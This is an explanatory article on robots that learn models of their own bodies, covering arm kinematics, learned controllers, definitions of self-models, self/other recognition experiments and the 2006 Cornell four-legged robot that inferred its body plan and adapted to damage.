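# Robots that learn models of their own bodies, and the safety of learned behaviour

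## How a robot is normally given its body model and its behaviour

A robot is a machine in which a computer reads sensors and drives motors. To move the machine usefully, the computer needs a description of the body (how long the limbs are, where the joints sit, how much each part weighs) and a rule for choosing motor commands. In most robots, engineers write the description into a file and program either the movements or the method that calculates them.

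Since the 1990s researchers have also built robots that learn their body model or their behaviour. Some start without a description of their own body. They make exploratory movements, record the sensor readings, and fit a model of the body, called a self-model, to the data. In other projects engineers specify only a score, such as the distance walked in a minute, and a computer searches for movements that raise it. Such robots could keep working after damage or in conditions that their designers did not foresee, but they may also be harder to predict, because no person wrote the body model or the movements.

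A very small robot is enough to show what the ordinary method involves and where it goes wrong.

### A two-joint arm and its description

A simple example is a robot arm with a shoulder and an elbow that has to reach a cup on a shelf. The upper arm is 40 cm long, the forearm is 30 cm long, and both move in one vertical plane. The upper arm is at an angle *a* above the horizontal, and the forearm bends away from the line of the upper arm by an angle *b*. These two angles determine the position of every part of the arm, so it has two degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move (usually one per joint). A human arm has seven, not counting the fingers, according to the MIT OpenCourseWare notes *Planar Kinematics*. Each joint of the example arm has a motor that turns it and a sensor that measures its angle.

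A robot's morphology is the shape of its body and the way its parts connect. Engineers usually describe it in a text file using the Unified Robot Description Format (URDF), which the developers of the Robot Operating System, a widely used set of robot software, introduced in 2009. *Understanding URDF* (Tola and Corke, 2023) explains the format with a robot much like this arm, which has two joints and three rigid pieces, or links, one of which is the base. For each link, the file can hold the mass, centre of mass, resistance to turning, and a shape for drawing the robot and detecting collisions. For each joint, it holds the two links it connects and whether it turns or slides, and can add the axis and safety limits.

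Most of this is optional, and a valid link needs only a unique name. *Extracting Semantics* (2026) treats a minimal description as a graph, with links as nodes and joints as edges, and notes that one physical camera may appear as several links.

The URDF format is still close to universal. Tola and Corke found that 11 of 12 common simulation tools could read it in June 2023. They also collected 322 URDF files covering 195 distinct robots, and they caution that two files for the same robot are not necessarily identical. The format cannot represent a link that bends. A URDF file is someone's description of a robot at a particular time, and it does not update itself when the robot changes.

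### Where the hand goes

Kinematics is the geometry of motion: how joint positions determine where the parts of the body are, leaving forces aside. For the arm, with L1 and L2 as the lengths of the upper arm and forearm, two equations give the horizontal distance x and the height y of the hand, both measured from the shoulder:

x = L1 cos(a) + L2 cos(a + b)

y = L1 sin(a) + L2 sin(a + b)

The first term in each line locates the elbow. The second adds the forearm, which makes an angle of a + b with the horizontal. Roboticists call this calculation of hand position from joint angles forward kinematics. If a is 30° and b is 60°, the forearm points straight up, and the hand is at x = 34.6 + 0 = 34.6 cm and y = 20 + 30 = 50 cm. Suppose the cup is there.

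A program that has to fetch the cup faces the reverse problem. It has the position of the cup, perhaps from a camera, and needs the angles. This is inverse kinematics, and for two joints a triangle solves it. The straight line from shoulder to cup is r = 60.8 cm long, and the law of cosines gives

cos(b) = (r² − L1² − L2²) / (2 · L1 · L2) = (3700 − 1600 − 900) / 2400 = 0.5

so b is either 60° or −60°. With b = 60° the shoulder angle is 30°, and the elbow hangs below the line to the cup. With b = −60° the shoulder angle is 80.6°, and the elbow sticks up above it. The hand ends in the same place. As MIT OpenCourseWare notes, the spare solution is useful in a crowded space, because one posture may hit something that the other clears. A cup more than 70 cm from the shoulder has no solution at all.

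Suppose the forearm is 27 cm long, 10% shorter than the 30 cm in the file, because someone fitted a replacement part or the old one bent. The program still solves the equations with 30 cm and gets 30° and 60°, so the hand stops at a height of 47 cm, 3 cm below the cup.

| Upper arm (cm) | Forearm (cm) | a | b | Hand at x, y (cm) | Miss (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 30° | 60° | 34.6, 50.0 | 0 |
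| 40 | 27 | 30° | 60° | 34.6, 47.0 | 3.0 |
| 36 | 30 | 30° | 60° | 31.2, 48.0 | 4.0 |
| 40 | 27 | 35.2° | 50.6° | 34.6, 50.0 | 0 |

In every posture, the miss equals the length the link has lost and points along that link. A miss of 3 cm is probably enough to make the robot knock a cup over instead of grasping it.

The joint sensors do not detect the error. The shoulder sensor reads 30° and the elbow sensor reads 60°, the angles set by the program, so every number inside the control system matches the plan. Only a sensor that registers the hand or the cup, such as a camera or a touch sensor, could show the error. The last row of the table shows that the shortened arm can still reach the cup at slightly different angles. The arm has lost very little ability, and the error comes from one wrong number in its description.

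### Forces, control and simulation

Kinematics leaves out weight and speed. Dynamics covers them: how forces, masses and friction determine motion over time. Give the example arm 1 kg at the elbow and 1 kg at the hand, and ignore the rest of its weight. In the reaching posture both masses sit 34.6 cm out from the shoulder, so the shoulder motor must supply about 6.8 newton-metres of torque (turning force) just to hold the arm still. Once the hand lifts a 300 g cup, the figure is 7.8. The geometry is the same as before, but a motor command that ignored the cup would let the arm sag. The general equation for a jointed arm has the form

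torque = M(θ) θ̈ + c(θ, θ̇) + g(θ)

where θ stands for the joint angles, and one and two dots stand for their speeds and accelerations. The first term accelerates the links, the second accounts for the forces that arise because the joints are already moving, and the third holds the arm up against gravity. Friction comes on top, and engineers often know it only roughly.

A program can use the dynamics to build a forward model, a function that predicts the next state from the present state and an action. For the arm, this function takes the current angles, speeds and motor torques and returns the angles and speeds a hundredth of a second later. An inverse model takes a desired result and returns the action that should produce it. The triangle calculation above is a simple inverse model for positions.

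Something still has to send commands from moment to moment, and that is the controller, the rule that turns sensor readings into motor commands (in work on learning, the usual word is policy). A basic hand-written one fits on a line:

commanded joint speed = K × (target angle − measured angle)

If K is 2 per second and an elbow is 60° short of its target, the controller commands 120° per second at first and slows down as the gap closes. After half a second about 37% of the gap remains, and after two seconds less than 2%. An engineer can derive these figures from the rule for any starting angle before the arm is powered on, provided that the motor can deliver the speeds. The same algebra shows that if the target keeps moving at a steady speed, the joint trails behind it by a fixed amount. Engineers correct this by adding a second term that grows with the accumulated error, and they can calculate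 the effect of that term too.

A simulator is a program that repeatedly applies a forward model to move a virtual copy of the robot through a virtual world. Hu, Lin and Lipson describe the usual order of work in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). Engineers draw the robot in design software, write its kinematic equations, estimate its physical coefficients, and test and program the simulated version before building the real one. They note that learning on the physical robot is slow, uses energy and carries risk.

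The chip maker NVIDIA makes a similar case in *Isaac Lab* (2025), the technical report on its current robot simulator. High-speed collisions and hardware faults are dangerous and hard to stage, so data from physical robots under-represents them. Simulators are also fast. Isaac Lab can run thousands of copies of a scene in parallel on graphics processors, and NVIDIA reports that the simulator's predecessor, Isaac Gym, cut training times for complex tasks from days to hours. Isaac Lab can load the robot's body from a URDF file, among other formats. If the file gives the forearm's length as 30 cm, the forearm is 30 cm long in every copy.

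### Searching for a behaviour instead of writing it

Writing a controller by hand is manageable for an arm with two joints and a stationary cup. It is much harder for a walking machine with a dozen joints, because nobody can easily specify which leg should push when. The alternative is to write an objective, which is a score, and have a computer search for or learn a controller that scores well. For the arm, the objective could be minus the distance from hand to cup, so the best possible score is zero.

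Evolution-like search repeatedly varies candidate solutions, scores them and keeps the better ones. For example, an arm reaching for a cup might start with guessed joint angles of 20° and 50°, which leave the hand 15.5 cm from the cup. The search makes two copies of this guess with small random changes. One has angles of 26° and 48° and misses by 10.2 cm; the other has angles of 14° and 53° and misses by 20.4 cm. The search discards the second copy and varies the first again. After enough rounds the hand reaches the cup, without anyone using trigonometry to calculate the angles.

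For a real robot, the candidate is usually a neural network, a function made of many simple units that each take a weighted sum of their inputs and pass on a transformed result. The search changes the weights. *Exploring the effects of robotic design on learning and neural control* (2023) describes one of the simplest versions of this search, for robots with legs, wheels or both. Each controller had 40 weights, arranged in a 5 by 8 grid. A run kept 100 controllers. In every generation it made a copy of each one with small random changes, and the copy replaced the original only if it scored higher. Over 3,000 generations, a run had to score 300,000 new candidates. At ten seconds a trial, this would take about 35 days without a break on a physical robot, so this kind of search is normally done in a simulator.

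*Challenges and Opportunities of Evolutionary Robotics* (2007) presented artificial evolution as a way to produce controllers without engineers having to program every behaviour separately. People still decide how the robots are scored, selected and tested. In *Morphological Development at the Evolutionary Timescale* (2020), the score was the distance a simulated robot covered in 60 seconds, and the five best robots of each generation survived and produced three mutated children each. Each trial began with a short drop to the ground, so the researchers kept the motors off for the first 9.4 seconds to prevent robots from benefiting from bouncing.

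The body can vary as well. *Generational Replacement and Learning for High-Performing and Diverse Populations in Evolvable Robots* (2026) describes a search that produces 200 new robots per generation. A mutation adds or removes up to three body modules, and each new robot then goes through a learning phase that tunes its control parameters. The search limits bodies to 20 modules because robots kept growing in preliminary runs without a cap. The researchers in both projects wrote none of the movements themselves, but they did have to consider which results the score would favour by accident.

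Reinforcement learning also improves a controller by trial and error, but it uses what happens during a trial as well as the final outcome. At each time step the policy receives the current state and picks an action, and the simulator (or the physical world) returns the next state and a number, the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the weights so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more likely, and the loop starts again. The objective is the total reward over the trial, usually with later rewards counting slightly less:

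r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …, with γ a little below 1

Suppose that every hundredth of a second the arm receives a reward equal to minus its distance from the cup. A two-second reach then produces 200 rewards, whereas the evolution-like search above had a single score. The arm earns a higher total by reaching the cup quickly, because every moment spent far from it lowers the total.

Neither method, as set up here, specifies whether the elbow should be up or down. Both postures put the hand on the cup, so a score for the final position rates them equally, even if a glass lamp stands where the raised elbow would go. An engineer solving the triangle by hand would see both answers and have to choose, while a search returns whichever it reaches first. If the trials ran in a simulator with a 30 cm forearm, the best-scoring angles will miss by the same 3 cm on the shortened arm. This is a simple case of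 what roboticists call the reality gap between simulated and physical performance.

This raises two questions. The first is whether a robot can work out a description of its own body from its movements and sensor readings. A technician with a ruler can correct the forearm length in a minute, but a damaged robot may be somewhere no technician can go, and the damage may be harder to describe than one wrong length. The second is what assurance people have, when no one wrote the behaviour, that the robot will do what they want and avoid what they would have ruled out had they thought of it. Anyone who reads the one-line controller can work out what it will do, but 40 weights that survived 300,000 trials cannot be read this way.

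## What counts as a self-model

Researchers use the term "self-model" for several different things. A definition that separates robots with a self-model from ordinary ones needs three conditions:

1. The self-model represents the robot's own body.
2. It predicts the effects of the robot's actions.
3. The robot can revise it from its own data.

No single source gives this definition, which combines several. *On the origins of self-modeling* (Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes self-modelling as the process by which an animal or machine learns a predictive model of its own dynamics, so that it can try out behaviours without physically performing them. *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (Hu, Chen and Lipson, 2022) stresses that the model of the body is separate from the model of the surroundings and the task. A tennis player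 who takes up badminton has to learn new rules, but not how to run or hold a racquet. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that go on learning after delivery, makes the clearest case for revision, on the grounds that a body model goes out of date when parts wear out or break, or when someone upgrades them.

Some authors use the term more broadly. Hu, Chen and Lipson also count models that engineers program from equations or design drawings, so by their definition almost every robot has a self-model. *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems* (2024) uses the term for a neural network's predictions of its own internal states, without reference to a body.

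*Body models in humans, animals, and robots* (Hoffmann, 2020) distinguishes the lasting body model from the momentary body state. For the two-joint arm, the forearm's length of 30 cm belongs to the model, and the elbow's angle of 60° belongs to the state. Any robot with joint sensors updates the elbow angle many times a second, but only a robot with a self-model can revise the forearm length.

### Similar ideas

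| | Represents the robot's own body | Predicts effects of actions | Robot revises it from its own data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory-supplied description | Yes | Yes, with a program that uses it | No |
| Calibration of known parameters | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, within a fixed structure |
| System identification | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes |
| World model of the surroundings | No | Yes | Often |
| Digital twin kept by engineers | Yes | Yes | No, engineers do |
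| Body schema | A person's or animal's body | Yes | Yes, through the nervous system |

Calibration is the most borderline case. Engineers describe each link of the iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, with two lengths and two angles. In one procedure that Hoffmann describes, the robot touches one hand with the other while both its cameras record the contact. If the calculated positions of the contact point differ, software adjusts the lengths and angles to reduce the mismatch. This would correct the model if a forearm were 27 cm long instead of 30 cm. It could not discover an extra joint, because none of the adjustable numbers represents one. A robot that calibrates itself this way meets the three conditions, but its self-model is narrow.

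System identification means fitting a model to measurements of a physical system, such as a furnace or a robot arm. Learning a self-model is a special case in which the robot collects data about its own body and keeps the resulting model. A digital twin is a simulated copy of a particular machine that engineers update to match it. It may contain the same equations as a self-model, but a robot that relies on a digital twin stops getting corrections if it loses contact with the engineers.

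A world model predicts what happens outside the body, such as a cup falling when pushed. A walking robot's self-model is hard to separate from a world model, because the distance the robot covers in a step depends on the floor. Hu, Chen and Lipson trained a model for a legged robot with 12 motors to predict its change of position and orientation from five camera images and a motor command. The model learned the effects of friction as well as those of the robot's geometry and weight. They varied the friction and floor textures in simulation to keep the model from overfitting to one floor, so it models the body on a range of floors.

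*Body schema or the body as its own best model* (Hoffmann, 2022) follows psychologists in using "body schema" for the sensory and motor capacities that guide movement without awareness, and "body image" for a person's perceptions, attitudes and beliefs about their body. The body schema probably inspired robot self-models more than any other concept did, but it is much less precise. Hoffmann calls both terms umbrella notions for a range of observations, with no specific mechanism behind them, whereas engineers can inspect everything in a robot's software.

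### Shape, geometry and forces

A self-model can cover the body's morphology, kinematics, dynamics or a combination of these. A robot cannot predict the effect of an action from its body's shape alone, so a morphological self-model normally includes kinematics too.

In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021), Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues built a model of this combined kind. It takes a point in space and a set of joint angles, and outputs zero if the point lies on the surface of the robot's body. They argue that models that predict only the hand's position are of little use in a crowded space. For the arm reaching for a cup, only a model of the whole arm would predict that the raised elbow hits the lamp. Predicting that the arm sags when it lifts the cup takes a dynamic self-model rather than either kind of geometric model.

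Self-models also differ in how easily people can read them. In an explicit model, as Hoffmann defines it, each number corresponds to something in the body, such as the length of the left forearm. The four-legged robot of 2006 inferred a model of this kind. In an implicit model, the information is spread across the weights of a neural network, and no single weight represents the forearm's length. This makes errors harder to find, because people can't check individual weights against measurements of the body. But they can still check the model's predictions. Chen and colleagues could query their network at many points, draw the body shape it predicted, and compare the drawing with the robot.

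### Hard cases

An ordinary thermostat has no self-model because it predicts nothing. It only compares the room temperature with a setting and switches the heating on or off. A more advanced thermostat could learn how long the room takes to warm up. It would then predict the effects of its actions and correct its predictions, but it would be modelling the room rather than itself.

An arm with a perfect but fixed description of itself also falls outside the definition. It would probably reach the cup more accurately than an arm with a learned model (Chen and colleagues' model was accurate to about 1% of the workspace). It would be at a disadvantage only after someone fitted a different forearm.

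A walking policy that adapts to a heavier load or a weak motor is harder to classify. It may well encode something about the body in its weights, but it counts as a self-model only if someone can extract predictions from it and test them. According to Kwiatkowski and colleagues, conventional reinforcement learning combines the body and the task in one statistical model, so there is no separate body model to reuse. They separated the two in simulated robots by first training a self-model on random movements, then using its predictions to train a walking policy. To get a jumping policy, they changed the reward from forward speed to upward speed and trained on the same self-model, without collecting new data.

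Skilful movement is not enough evidence of a self-model either. Hoffmann gives the example of the octopus. Researchers have found no map of the body in its central nervous system. One hypothesis is that it reaches by making a bend in the arm, pointing the base at the target, and sending the bend along the arm until the suckers touch something. If so, it need not represent the arm's length. Some mechanical walkers can walk down a ramp with no motors, sensors or controller.

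The last case is a robot holding a tool. In people, the body schema can stretch to include a tool, according to the survey *Sensorimotor representation learning for an "active self" in robots* (2020). Toshimitsu, Kawaharazuka and colleagues (2025), in *DIJE*, show how something similar can happen in a robot. Their software estimates how each pixel in the camera image moves when each joint moves:

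u = J q̇

Here q̇ is the list of joint speeds, u is the pixel's velocity in the image, and J is a small table of numbers that links them. When the measured velocity differs from the predicted one, the software corrects the entries in J for the joints that were moving. J starts at zero, and in a reaching test the arm moved away from its target before the estimates improved. The robot later used the same controller to steer the head of a vacuum cleaner and the tip of a rake held in both hands.

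This software treats a rake in the robot's grip as part of the body, like the hand, because both move predictably with the joints. It is therefore reasonable to count a tool as part of the modelled body while the robot holds it. The software did not register the robot's own shoulder as part of the body, because the shoulder was not moving. The pixel estimates are a borderline self-model because they meet the three conditions, but the method works only while the body is in the picture and nothing hides it.

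### How a robot identifies its own body

A robot that learns its shape from a camera has to distinguish its own body from any people or other robots in the room. Hu and colleagues did not face this problem in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* because they filmed their robot arm alone.

The methods from 2003 to 2006 that Toshimitsu and colleagues cite moved the robot and searched the image for motion that followed the joints. In *Robot self/other distinction* (2020), Lanillos, Pages and Cheng placed a robot with a seven-joint arm in front of a mirror. The robot waved its hand with random pauses and learned to predict where the hand would appear. Each accurate prediction raised the estimated probability that the robot was seeing itself, and each inaccurate one lowered it. The robot identified itself in all 100 runs, ten at each of ten positions. It also correctly distinguished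 itself from a similar robot that made the same movements at different times, and from a person who tried to copy it.

Lanillos and colleagues expected that the method would wrongly classify a perfectly synchronised copy as the robot itself. They also note that the robot did not pass the original mirror test, in which an animal uses its reflection to find a mark on its own body.

In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (June 2026), Chen, Gao and colleagues tested a method on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot 1.32 m tall. The method takes as input the robot's 29 joint angles and the direction it faces (its global yaw). A fixed camera 1.93 m in front of the robot films the scene, and an existing image-segmentation program extracts two silhouettes, one of the robot and one of a person or another robot. Nobody labels which silhouette is the robot's,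 and the method has no kinematic model. The software also ignores where the robot stands and rescales the silhouettes, so that neither position nor apparent size reveals which one is the robot.

One neural network converts the 30 numbers into a short list of numbers (a vector), and another does the same for each silhouette. The software compares the vectors and picks the silhouette with the higher similarity score. Training these networks without labels is the difficult part, and it relies on timing. The robot's joint angles must match one of the two silhouettes in the same frame, but they are unlikely to match a silhouette from another moment.

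During training, the software combines the two silhouette vectors from each frame, giving more weight to the one that better matches the joint angles. The weights are proportional to exp(similarity / 0.003), so scores of 0.80 and 0.79 produce weights of about 97% and 3%. Training then rewards the networks when the joint angles match the combined vector from their own frame better than those from the 31 other frames in the batch. Giving more weight to a person's silhouette does not help, because it changes independently of the robot's joints, so over many frames the networks come to give more weight to the robot's silhouette.

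Chen and colleagues trained and tested the method separately on 25,667 real frames of the robot with a person and on 9,000 simulated frames with two identical robots. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Method | Robot and person | Two identical robots |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 99.69% | 99.50% |
| Same method with equal weights | 75.09% | 95.78% |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.05% | 61.67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.91% | 59.44% |
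| LLaVA v1.6 | 77.02% | 48.78% |
| InstructBLIP | 46.90% | 51.28% |

The last four are general-purpose models that process images and text. They received the joint angles and the scene but no training on the task, so the comparison is weak evidence of what they could learn.

The test with two robots is more informative than the one with a robot and a person, because a person and a robot have different outlines and the software might partly rely on that. It is also more artificial, because the two robots never shared a scene. The researchers paired silhouettes at random from separate simulated samples, so the robots rarely had similar poses. Two identical robots facing the same way and moving in step would produce nearly the same silhouette, and the method would have little to tell them apart by. The method also always chose between two candidates, one of which was the robot, so the test did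 not cover crowds or scenes in which the robot was out of view.

The 99.69% figure may slightly overstate the accuracy because it equals the best validation result from a comparison of settings. In that comparison, shortening the vectors from 16 numbers to 8 reduced accuracy to 75.38%.

The researchers then used the selected silhouettes to train a self-model of the robot's three-dimensional shape at different joint angles. They measured the overlap between predicted and true silhouettes, where 1 is a perfect match. The overlap was 0.902, the same as with perfectly labelled silhouettes. It fell to 0.867 when they deliberately replaced 10% of the silhouettes with the other body's, and to 0.107 when they replaced 50%. With some wrong silhouettes in its training data, the model began to predict parts of the robot's body where the other figure stood. A robot that misidentifies itself therefore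 learns an inaccurate model of its body, and would use that model to plan its movements.

This second stage does use some prior knowledge of the body. The network's designers grouped the joints into a torso, two arms and two legs, and gave the network the robot's approximate location, but not its link lengths or joint positions.

Using the learned model, the physical robot brought its hand within 10 cm of a small lamp in 44 of 50 attempts, which was close enough to switch the lamp on. It also reached through a round hole in a board in 10 of 14 settings. It copied human poses with an average error of 3.6 cm, but needed external support to stay upright because the self-model includes only geometry, not weight or balance.

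## Inferring a body by experiment: the four-legged robot of 2006

The humanoid in the previous section learned its own outline from thousands of camera images. In 2006 a much simpler robot made 16 movements, from which a computer worked out how the robot's limbs connected. The only evidence was two measurements per movement, the body's sideways tilt and its forward or backward tilt. Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built the robot at Cornell University and described it in *Science* that November. The computer used its model of the body to plan a way of walking. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the computer corrected the model and planned a different walk.

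A damaged robot can also recover by trying movements until one works. The Cornell team estimated that this takes hundreds or thousands of physical trials, most of which a robot with a self-model can run in simulation instead. Bongard told Scientific American that the main advance was that the robot recovered by building a model of itself, more than the recovery itself.

### What the robot had and what the software was given

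The robot looked like a starfish, with a square main body and a leg on each side. Each leg had an upper and a lower part, with motorised joints at the hip and knee, eight in all. *Automated Synthesis of Body Schema using Multiple Sensor Modalities* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006), an earlier paper on the same machine, gives the main body's width as 14 cm and the lengths of the leg parts as 9.5 cm and 12.5 cm.

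Each joint had a sensor for its angle, and two more sensors measured the tilt of the main body. The angle sensors only confirmed that the motors had reached the commanded positions, so everything the computer learned about the body came from the tilt. Tilt is informative because a limb pushing against the ground lifts its side of the body. In the earlier paper, Bongard and colleagues compared tilt with foot contact and the height of the belly above the ground on the easier problem of estimating leg lengths, and found that only tilt was necessary for good estimates.

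The software did not start from nothing. Bongard (2009), in *Accelerating Self-Modeling in Cooperative Robot Teams*, lists what a later version took as given:

- There are eight motorised parts, and the mass and shape of each is known.
- The parts lie flat and join at right angles.
- A positive motor command rotates a part upward, and a negative one rotates it downward.

The software also had a physics simulator, which supplied gravity, friction and collisions. Quanta Magazine (2019) describes this sort of help as "hints about physics". The software was not given the arrangement of the eight limbs. A candidate body could be any flat arrangement of them, including a long chain or a branching tree. Bongard told *Science News* that there were about 100,000 possibilities (Weiss, 2006).

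In the 2009 version, two numbers per limb describe an arrangement: the part the limb attaches to and the position on that part's edge. A limb can attach only to the main body or to a limb with a lower number. Limb 1 must therefore attach to the main body, which is correct, and limb 2 has a 50% chance of being attached to the right part by chance alone. Bongard acknowledges that this makes the low-numbered limbs easier to infer.

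### The procedure, step by step

1. The robot makes a random movement and holds the final pose while the tilt is recorded.
2. The computer generates 15 random candidate bodies and adjusts each one until, in simulation, the same movement produces roughly the same tilt.
3. The computer simulates possible next movements on all 15 candidates and selects the one for which their predicted tilts differ most.
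4. The robot performs that movement, and the computer adjusts the candidates again to fit every measurement so far.
5. After 16 cycles, the computer takes the most accurate candidate and searches for a sequence of movements that carries the simulated body forward.
6. The robot performs that sequence.

If later readings do not match the model, the loop starts again from the best model so far.

Steps 2 and 4 adjust the candidates using a form of the evolution-like search described earlier, applied to bodies instead of behaviours. Bongard's 2009 version changes one number at a time and makes 200 attempts per cycle to lower each candidate's error. The error is the average difference, in degrees, between the robot's tilts and the candidate's tilts for the same movements.

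That version has 36 possible movements, all starting with the robot lying flat. In eight of them, one joint rotates its limb 30° downward and the other seven rotate theirs upward. In the remaining 28, one for each pair of joints, two joints rotate their limbs downward. Limbs that point upward do not affect the tilt, so each movement tests only one or two limbs.

### Choosing the most informative movement

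Step 3 is the distinctive part of the method. An invented example, with three candidates instead of 15 and only sideways tilt, shows how it works. Suppose the candidates differ only in where limb 5 is attached, which is the left leg in candidate A, the front leg in B and the right leg in C. The computer can choose between pushing down the upper left leg, which is in the same place in all three, and pushing down limb 5. Positive numbers mean the body tilts to the right.

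| Movement | A predicts | B predicts | C predicts | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the upper left leg down | 10° | 11° | 12° | 0.7 |
| Push limb 5 down | 10° | 0° | −10° | 66.7 |

The variance is the average squared distance of the predictions from their mean. For the upper left leg the mean is 11°, so the variance is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or about 0.7. For limb 5 the mean is 0°, and the variance is (100 + 0 + 100) / 3, or about 66.7.

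Suppose also that the simulation is only accurate to about 2°. If the robot pushes its upper left leg down and tilts by 11°, all three candidates are still plausible, and the robot has learned almost nothing from the movement. If it pushes limb 5 down and tilts by −9°, candidate A is wrong by 19°, B by 9° and C by 1°. Any reading from this second movement would have counted heavily against at least two of the three.

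The computer keeps adjusting A and B rather than deleting them, and one way to reduce their error is to move limb 5 to the correct leg. The candidates may then still differ about some other limb, which the next experiment tests.

Large differences between predictions are not always useful. A movement that leaves the robot balanced on two opposite legs could tip it either way, so even a nearly perfect model may predict the wrong result. Bongard's 2009 version therefore subtracts a penalty for such movements.

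The general method is older than the robot. Bongard and Lipson (2005), in *Nonlinear System Identification Using Coevolution of Models and Tests*, call it the estimation-exploration algorithm. It runs two searches, one for models that explain all the results so far and one for tests on which those models' predictions differ. They tried it on several problems, including one unrelated to robots, which was to infer the hidden rules by which a small abstract machine accepts or rejects strings of ten binary digits. With tests chosen this way, the algorithm could find a perfect model after the machine had classified about 200 of the 1,024 possible strings, and for most of the 30 machines it needed significantly fewer strings than with random tests.

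Bongard and Lipson also explain that the method fails when the candidates have all become alike, because they then make the same predictions even when they share a mistake. In the invented case, if three candidates all wrongly placed limb 5 on the left leg, the computer would have no reason to test that placement. The algorithm has to keep its candidates varied to reduce this risk. The method also fails if none of the available tests can reveal the mistake.

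### Comparison with random movements

The Cornell team compared the full method with two simpler ones in which the robot made random movements. One collected all 16 results before fitting any models, and the other refitted the models after each movement. Each method had 30 runs before the damage and 30 after it, with 16 movements per run and a similar amount of computing (about 250,000 simulations before the damage).

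| | Random movements, models fitted at the end | Random movements, models refitted each time | Movements chosen by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with the correct arrangement | 7 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Mean model error before damage | 9.62 cm | 9.7 cm | 7.31 cm |
| Mean error in length of damaged leg | 5.60 cm | 4.55 cm | 2.17 cm |

Before the damage, refitting after each random movement was no better than fitting once at the end. The benefit came from choosing the movements.

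The number of correct arrangements is the weakest part of this evidence, because a gap as wide as 13 to 7 would occur by chance in roughly one comparison out of ten even if the methods were equally good. The errors in centimetres are more convincing. Before the damage, the full method's advantage was about 2.3 cm, while runs of the same method typically varied by less than 1.5 cm.

The damaged leg was 9.7 cm long. The full method's estimates were off by an average of 22% of that length, and those of the two random methods by 58% and 47%. The full method's estimates also varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.55 cm against about 3 cm for the other two. All the runs after damage started from the same good model of the intact robot, so their task was easier than that of the runs that started from random bodies.

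Even so, the full method got the arrangement wrong in 17 of 30 runs, so a robot that ran it only once would more likely than not have inferred the wrong body plan.

### Estimating an error that the robot cannot measure

The researchers could tell which runs had failed because they knew what the robot looked like. The robot's software didn't have the true arrangement, which it was meant to infer, so it could only check how well a model reproduced the tilts recorded so far. A model of the wrong body may reproduce 16 pairs of tilts quite well. Bongard and Lipson call the mismatch between predicted and recorded tilts the subjective error, and the real difference between model and body the objective error.

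A second clue to the true error is how much the candidates disagree, which the software can calculate without outside help. The team ranked the 30 runs twice, once by how much their final candidates disagreed and once by the size of the true error. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.425, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. A correlation this strong would arise by chance less than 2% of the time.

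If a robot's candidate models still disagree after 16 movements, it could treat this as a rough warning to keep experimenting before it plans a walk. But the correlation of 0.425 is moderate, with many exceptions, and close agreement does not prove that a model is right.

For the walking experiments, the team used the best model from the run whose candidates agreed most, and that model had the correct arrangement. This was a fair way to choose, because it used only information available to the software, but it required 30 runs of 16 movements each, or 480 movements in total unless runs shared measurements. The usual description of the robot, that it learned its body in 16 movements, is true of a single run but leaves out the selection among runs.

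### Walking before and after damage

The computer searched for a gait 30 times using the chosen model, each time from different random starting behaviours, and the robot then performed all 30 results. It also performed 30 random behaviours for comparison. The planned gaits generally moved it forward, while the random behaviours showed no such trend. Weiss notes that the designers had specified the goal of travelling as far as possible, but not how to achieve it.

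The model had been fitted only to tilts, but it was a complete simulated body, so the simulator could calculate how far it would travel. Because the model was explicit, the researchers could also check it by looking at a picture of the simulated robot.

The physical robot's movements resembled the simulated ones, but the distances did not match exactly. The team thought this was partly due to friction and to symmetrical postures from which the robot could tip in more than one direction. The tilt measurements probably could not have corrected either problem. In the version that Bongard describes, the robot holds still while its tilt is measured, and a stationary pose reveals little about how a foot slides.

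In the damage test, the robot lost the lower part of one leg. The computer started again from its model of the intact robot, inferred that the leg was shorter, and planned a new gait that kept the robot moving forward. At this stage, the software let it change only the sizes of the limbs in the model, not their arrangement. It could therefore represent a missing lower leg, but not a jammed joint or a leg pushed round to another side of the body.

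It is also uncertain how much of this the robot did by itself. The *Science* paper lists two tilt sensors, but *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (Koos, Cully and Mouret, 2013) reports that an external camera recorded the robot's orientation. In Bongard's 2009 experiments with the same robot, people measured the tilt by hand, to a tenth of a degree, and transferred the data on a memory card to a desktop computer, which did the modelling. Koos and colleagues point out that noisy readings from sensors on the robot could make the inference much less reliable.

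### A test on a six-legged robot

Koos and colleagues programmed their own version of the method for a six-legged robot with 18 motorised joints. They ran it five times on the intact robot and five times with each of three kinds of damage: an unpowered leg, a shortened leg and a missing hind leg. It found no working gait in any of these conditions. On the intact robot, a standard hand-designed gait covered 78 cm in three seconds, while the typical gait from the self-modelling method covered roughly 4 to 12 cm, depending on how much time the method was allowed.

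The 2006 paper gives two reasons why gaits worked less well on the physical robot than in simulation. Some of the inferred bodies were wrong. Others were adequate, but the gaits relied on details of the simulation that did not hold for the physical robot, and some made it fall over or walk backwards. This second problem is the reality gap again, and a more accurate body plan would not necessarily close it.

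The experiment raises serious doubts about how far the 2006 result generalises, although it was not an exact repetition. The robot had more than twice as many joints, the software was a reimplementation, and there were only five runs per condition. Each run took about 250 minutes, and the robot moved for fewer than four of them. Most of the time went on computing, which has since become cheaper.

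Koos and colleagues also raise a more basic objection, that the method tries to infer the whole body, including details that may not matter for the task. A robot that only has to walk home may not need the exact length of a leg it could hold off the ground. Their own algorithm lets a robot recover without diagnosing the damage.

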